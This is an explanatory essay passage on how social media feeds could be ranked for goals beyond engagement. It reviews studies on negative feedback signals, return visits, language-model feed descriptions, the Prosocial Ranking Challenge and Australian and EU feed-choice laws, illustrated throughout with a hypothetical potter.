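How platforms choose survey questions also limits what they can learn from the answers. Suppose users say they want fewer quarrels but visit less when they see fewer. A platform that keeps only the survey questions that raise retention would drop this one, even though it would reveal a conflict between what users want and how often they visit. Tests lasting a week or two are also too short for such a conflict to develop fully. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes a collaboration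 with Meta on a longer experiment, in which volunteers' feeds respond to their feedback over several months.

### Judging common signals by a rare one

Users give platforms some clear feedback without a survey. On Twitter, for instance, they could click "See less often" on a notification that recommended a tweet. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used this rare signal to work out how much the common ones reveal about what users value. Their key assumption is that nobody clicks "See less often" on something they value.

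The calculation is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose that when people open a notification they don't value, they click "See less often" 4 per cent of the time. If this click follows 1.4 per cent of all opened notifications, then 1.4/4, or 35 per cent, of those notifications were unwanted, and 65 per cent were valued. If it follows only 0.28 per cent of the notifications that people replied to, then 7 per cent of those were unwanted and 93 per cent were valued. In general,

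P(valued | action) = 1 − s/c,

where s is the rate of "See less often" clicks after the action, and c is the rate among unwanted notifications.

The platform can read s, but not c, from its logs because it doesn't know which notifications were unwanted. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated the missing quantities by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those the algorithm chose. They call this approach rough and say it needs care.

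They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows, for each action, the estimated probability that a user who took it valued the notification. Without any information about the user's behaviour, the probability is 0.5.

| Action | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
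| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

In the first version, most actions seemed to be evidence that the user did not value the tweet. This happened because people often open a notification to see what it is before rejecting it, so "See less often" clicks are more common among opened notifications than unopened ones. The final version accounts for this. If c were 2 per cent for unwanted notifications in general but 4 per cent for opened ones, using the lower figure in the example above would wrongly suggest that people valued only 30 per cent of what they opened.

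Unlike a fixed set of weights, the model can be refitted whenever behaviour changes, for example when videos start to play automatically and watching one becomes weaker evidence of what a user wants. Milli, Belli and Hardt evaluated the model by checking whether its probabilities looked sensible. This is fairly weak support, since they had already revised the model after an earlier version looked wrong. They did not report whether recommendations based on the model left users better off.

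The method fails if some people who don't value a post are much less likely than others to say so. Suppose the potter and others like her reply angrily to tweets they would rather not have seen, but are so absorbed in the argument that they click "See less often" on only 0.4 per cent of them. If they still click it on 0.28 per cent of all the tweets they reply to, then 70 per cent of those tweets were unwanted, but the model would still estimate that they valued 93 per cent. X's later trouble with angry replies suggests this is a realistic risk. The key assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, for instance if the potter clicks "See less often" on a friend's tweet because he has already phoned her with the news.

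Negative signals seem to carry useful information even when they are rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were about 0.5 per cent as common as positive ones. Adding predicted dislikes to the ranking still raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 per cent.

### Reading value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look at when a user comes back and ignore how long each visit lasts. They build on the two-systems model, in which a user stops visiting as soon as visits become worse than her alternatives. In their version, past visits raise or lower how often she returns, and impulse can also bring her back.

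Their key assumption is that the pull of a moreish visit fades faster than the pull of a useful one. The rate at which she opens the app at time t is

μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))],

where μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum runs over her past visits, at times t′. For each past visit, α₁ is the expected number of extra visits it causes through impulse and α₂ the number it causes through usefulness. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

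Suppose time is measured in days and β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values Agarwal and colleagues use in their simulations. An evening of quarrels causes 0.4 extra visits in total, purely through impulse, and an evening of glazing lessons causes the same number purely through usefulness. Immediately afterwards, the quarrels raise the potter's rate of visits by 1.6 a day and the lessons raise it by 0.4. A day later, the quarrels raise the rate by 0.03 and the lessons by 0.15. A system with data on many such visits can use this difference in timing to estimate how useful each kind of post is to her, then rank posts by that estimate alone.

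Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data will separate the two effects. The posts a user sees must be varied enough and must not depend on when she visited before. The second condition is hard to meet on a real platform, where the recommender learns from every visit. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes, so the tests show that the calculations work but not that real impulses fade quickly.

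Habit is the most obvious case in which the assumption fails. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, their use was still lower six weeks after the payments stopped, so past use can affect later use for weeks. The model would count this lasting effect as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which someone's visits may have little to do with how good the last one was. The model would also give wrong results in a collective trap, because it treats each user's visits as independent of everyone else's.

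Counting return visits can also undervalue useful posts. If a video shows the potter how to fix her kiln, she may close the app and spend the next two weeks making pots. By her own standards, the video was the best thing in her feed all month, but a system that measures value by how soon and how often she returns would learn to show her something else.

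## Objectives chosen by users, researchers or lawmakers

The potter could tell her platform that she needs kiln repair videos if it can't learn this from her return visits. Language models can now rank a feed using a few sentences from the user. Researchers have also tested their own objectives on other people's feeds, and lawmakers have begun to require platforms to offer particular kinds of feed.

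### Turning a request into a ranking

Suppose the potter types, "I want friendly posts about pottery, and nothing about prices." *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles such requests in two steps. A language model first discards posts that are irrelevant or that she has ruled out. It then scores each remaining post from 0 to 1 for how well it fits her description, and the highest-scoring posts go to the top. When the researchers combined the two steps, posts on topics the user had ruled out could still score highly by meeting the user's other wishes.

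The system ignores engagement, so it doesn't have to guess what a user wants from her clicks. Instead, she has to predict which posts will match her request. People often leave something important out of their requests. One participant asked for news about "my community" without saying where it was, and another asked for sports and got mostly soccer.

Popowski and colleagues had a language model interview people about the purpose of their feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, users marked how much it mattered. The model then wrote a longer description of what they wanted. It turned one request for unbiased news into a page of rules that gave top scores only to calm reports with sources and gave rumours zero.

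To test the interviews, the researchers asked 400 American users of X to describe a feed in their own words. They then randomly assigned people either to an interview or to written advice on what to consider, followed by a second attempt. Each participant rated twenty Bluesky posts from each of their two feeds, shown in random order.

| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
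|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interviews helped slightly. Out of twenty posts, people liked about one more and disliked about one fewer than in the feed built from their own description. In an earlier, smaller study, 40 per cent preferred the interview feed and 38 per cent the original, and both groups felt more strongly than people who had only received advice. After that study, the researchers added the question about how much each answer mattered, which may explain the improvement.

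Extra detail can obscure what a user cares about most. One participant in the earlier study asked for positive posts, ended up with a long description of high fashion, and preferred the original feed because it was more positive. Suppose a post's score is the share of a user's wishes it meets. If the potter asks only for cheerful posts, a cheerful post about a dog scores 1 and a gloomy post about glazes scores 0. If an interview adds four wishes about glazes, the dog post scores 0.2 and the glaze post could score 0.8.

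The interview may also create some of the preferences it records, since participants often copied the model's suggestions. That could help users who haven't decided what they want, but it gives the interviewer some influence over their decision. People who had been through an interview also rated posts from their original feed lower than the other group did. They may have become more demanding, or guessed which feed had taken more work and favoured it. The study lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether anyone would still like their feed a month later.

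Participants often wanted posts by particular people, but the system couldn't select posts that way, so it couldn't show the potter her friend's news. Asking for "posts that help me sell pots" wouldn't help much either, because the model can judge whether a post is about selling pots but has no record of which posts have led to sales.

### Reminders while scrolling

A description also goes out of date, and people forget they wrote it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to solve this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games". While they scroll, the extension sometimes asks whether a video fits one of these preferences, or suggests a new one after they dislike something. It also shows them summaries of what they have watched.

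Compass works on top of YouTube's recommender. A language model describes each upcoming video from its title, other details and three still images. Compass then compares the description with the user's preferences and removes videos she wants to avoid. If fewer than 6 per cent of her videos over the past 48 hours match something she wants more of, it searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's system then learns from these simulated reactions as if they were hers. If that doesn't work quickly enough, Compass inserts matching videos itself.

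The researchers tested Compass with 15 people over ten days. Eight used the full version, and seven used one in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or correct the feed.

| | Full version | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching what users wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

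One person with the separate page forgot the system existed. People with the full version also felt more in control of their feeds, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how purposefully they scrolled or whether they thought their time was well spent. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed such differences.

The comparison is good evidence that reminders make people revise their preferences, but weaker evidence that the resulting feed serves them better. Compass was programmed to add matching videos, so a higher share of them mainly shows that it worked as intended. The researchers found participants through personal connections and assigned them alternately, not at random. Participants also agreed to use another account or private browsing for any YouTube use outside the study, so their ordinary clicks there couldn't undo the changes to the feed.

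### Who uses the controls

Instagram offers a simpler control called Your Algorithm, which shows a user a list of topics drawn from her activity and lets her edit it to change what she sees. Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). The potter can ask for more ceramics, but she can't use a list of topics to say that she wants customers this month or that one friend matters more than the rest.

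Controls of this kind usually have few users. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely find feed settings and tend to forget them later, and that only a small fraction build a feed on platforms that allow it. Many more can use a feed that someone else has built. Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, according to Popowski and colleagues.

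A simple switch can attract more people. About a quarter of the volunteers in the 2023 experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed, though the share among all users may differ.

Low use of feed controls limits what a platform can achieve with them alone. If 3 per cent of users adjust their topics, the other 97 per cent still depend on what the platform infers from their behaviour. Low use doesn't show that people are happy with their feeds, because someone who presses "not interested" and sees no change has little reason to press it again.

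### Five rankings tested for six months

Researchers can choose an objective for everyone in an experiment, including people who would never open a settings page. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) mainly sought to reduce affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They held a competition for new ranking methods, from which expert judges picked three, and they added two of their own.

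From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of American users on Facebook, Reddit and X. Of the 9,386 people in the sample, 2,729 kept their normal feeds. The table gives the effect of each method on an index of polarisation, in standard deviations.

| Method | What it did | People | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
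| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | 1,391 | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's topics from 95 credible sources of varied politics | 1,444 | −0.044 |

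Across all five methods, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, because they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. For comparison, this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades.

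With the alternative rankings, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase shows that X's own ranking had not maximised the time these people spent there. Platforms can therefore sometimes pursue another aim without reducing the time users spend there. However, Diverse Approval reduced time on X.

The new feeds also made people's reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) accounted for most of the drop. Add News had both the largest effect on polarisation and the worst effect on experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that reading more about political opponents may just be depressing, and notes that the team hadn't refined its methods through user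 testing. Some methods also replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers.

Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down looks like the best compromise, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experiences. But the study was too small to tell the methods apart reliably, and the best of five uncertain results tends to look better than it is.

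The overall reduction in polarisation is more likely than not a small real effect. Three of the ten main outcomes the researchers had named in advance changed significantly. If nothing had really changed and the outcomes were independent, three or more would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold only about 1 per cent of the time, so the three results are unlikely all to be flukes. One of them could be, and the polarisation result passed only the 5 per cent threshold, while those for experience and time on X passed a stricter one of 1 per cent. However, all five methods pointed towards less polarisation, and two earlier experiments with different changes to people's news or feeds found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points.

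The study found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and writers had no reason to adapt to it. The point about phones seems plausible, but writers' adaptation could strengthen or weaken the effect, since Facebook's attempt to reward friendly conversation also rewarded quarrels. Some might write more generously, while others would learn which phrases a classifier counts as compassionate. Members of the team are now building feeds for Bluesky users, which could provide evidence on both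 points.

### Feeling informed and being right

Reducing hostility isn't the only public aim a ranking could have. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* beliefs describes an experiment that also measured whether people's beliefs were correct. First, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts arguing about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on the same topics, read three posts each and gave their views again. The researchers chose those posts in one of five ways:

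- at random
- by the total number of votes, whether for or against
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides
- by how much they were expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

Posts that the reader's own side approved of led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, but readers rated them as more insightful. Choosing posts that both sides approved of brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and choosing for accuracy improved people's factual judgements compared with random or engagement-based selection.

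This problem affects surveys as well as clicks. If a platform asked these readers which posts were insightful and ranked by their answers, it would favour the posts that misled them. A reader who mistakenly thinks she is well informed can't correct this by describing her ideal feed either.

The experiment was much simpler than a real platform. A personalised feed on X depends on a user's own history, not just her political side, and people see far more than three posts. Ranking for accuracy also requires knowing what is true, which is possible for some factual questions and forecasts, but not for whether a new law is fair or the potter's bowls are beautiful.

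### Goals a user may not share

Most people would rather be right than merely feel well informed, so a ranking that aims for accuracy may serve what users want on reflection. Lowering polarisation is more contested. A campaigner may think her opponents deserve her anger, and a ranking that makes her feel warmer towards them would work against her goal. She may also object that the experts who picked the methods had no right to choose her politics for her.

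The case for overruling a user whose feed leads her to insult people is that those people have interests too. But the same reasoning could justify almost any interference if very small or speculative harms were enough. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problem and say they aim to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it.

In practice, a platform would have to decide how much a public aim counts against what the user wants. It could use

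score = value to the user + λ × public value,

where λ sets the weight of the public aim. Suppose the potter's friend's news is worth 0.8 to her and has no public value, while a post about two rival parties saving a local market is worth 0.5 to her and has a public value of 0.4. The market story comes first if λ is above 0.75. An experiment can estimate how polarisation and satisfaction change with λ, but it can't determine how much satisfaction people should give up for less polarisation.

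A platform could avoid imposing the aim by offering the new ranking as an option, as the Bluesky feeds will do. But the people whose hostility most worries others probably won't choose a less hostile feed.

### What Australian and European law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required platforms to give users a choice of feed, without specifying what a feed should optimise for. Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house. Under a plan described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms must send new and existing users over 16 a notification asking them to choose a default feed, either one with personalised recommendations or one showing only the friends and creators they follow.

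GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts appear, not the order of their posts, though some coverage called the change a move to chronological feeds. Unless the detailed rules forbid it, Instagram could rank posts from the accounts a user follows by predicted engagement. The potter would then stop seeing quarrels between strangers but might still see a friend's quarrel first.

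The government is still consulting on those rules and has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law. According to Rintoul's *Social media laws*, the draft gave the communications minister power to decide which services must comply and which controls they must offer.

A notification reaches people who would never look for a setting, and a lasting default saves them from choosing again at every visit. But Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred recommendations to stay off until a user asked for them. The difference matters most for people who dismiss the notification without reading it.

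Viewers' choices also affect sellers. Suppose half the potter's views come from people who don't follow her, and 40 per cent of those people switch to a feed that shows only accounts they follow. She would lose a fifth of her views. A well-known potter whose viewers nearly all follow him would lose almost none. A choice that suits viewers could therefore make it harder for newcomers to find customers.

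The law's critics have mainly attacked its wider duty to prevent harm. Companies that breach it face fines of up to 5 per cent of their global revenue, and the opposition leader and the US ambassador warned of censorship, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The choice of feed is harder to call censorship because it doesn't remove anything from the platform.

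The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. That version doesn't have to be chronological, so a platform could show everyone the posts with the most comments overall, which would let a few keen commenters push quarrels to the top of other people's feeds.

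### Whether newest first is neutral

A feed that shows the newest posts first seems to avoid choosing an objective, because the platform doesn't judge what each post is worth. Anyone can check the order of the posts by looking at when they were posted. A regulator would find it much harder to check whether a feed helped a user's friendships.

The rule still favours people who post often. Suppose the other accounts a user follows together publish 50 posts a day. If the potter posts once a day, her posts make up about 2 per cent of the feed, and if she posts ten times, they make up 17 per cent. A friend who posts once a month takes up almost none of the feed, however much his news matters.

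The incentive can also leave everyone who posts worse off. Suppose ten potters share the same followers, who bring them a total of $100 a day in profit, divided in proportion to how often each potter posts. Each post costs $5 in effort. A potter who posts n times a day then earns

100 × n/(n + others' posts) − 5n.

If each of the ten potters does what is best for herself given what the others do, they each post 1.8 times a day on average. Each makes $10 and spends $9 on posting. If they all posted once a day, they would still make $10 each but spend only $5. But each would then post more to win a larger share. Real followers can mute someone who posts too much, and X's penalty for repeated posts by one author also limits the problem.

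In the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, people with chronological feeds saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Someone who wants less abuse and someone who wants less misinformation could therefore disagree about whether Facebook's chronological feed was better.

Around the same election, researchers also tested showing fewer reshared posts, showing less from like-minded sources, and removing political adverts. Like the chronological feeds, these changes had no detectable effect on polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks its results differed because it added or promoted posts that might bring the parties together, which none of the 2020 experiments did. If so, people who want less hostility would need a ranking designed to reduce it, not just a chronological feed.

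Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that social media companies, including Meta, often say people claim to prefer unranked feeds but use them less. People do use unranked feeds less, but that doesn't show that these feeds leave them worse off.

The experiments also changed only some users' feeds, while most writers kept posting for an audience that saw ranked feeds. Researchers could learn more about how writers adapt from Australia's law, because many of a potter's followers might switch feeds at once. If platforms record how often people post before and after the change, researchers could compare Australia with similar countries to see whether Australian potters start posting more.
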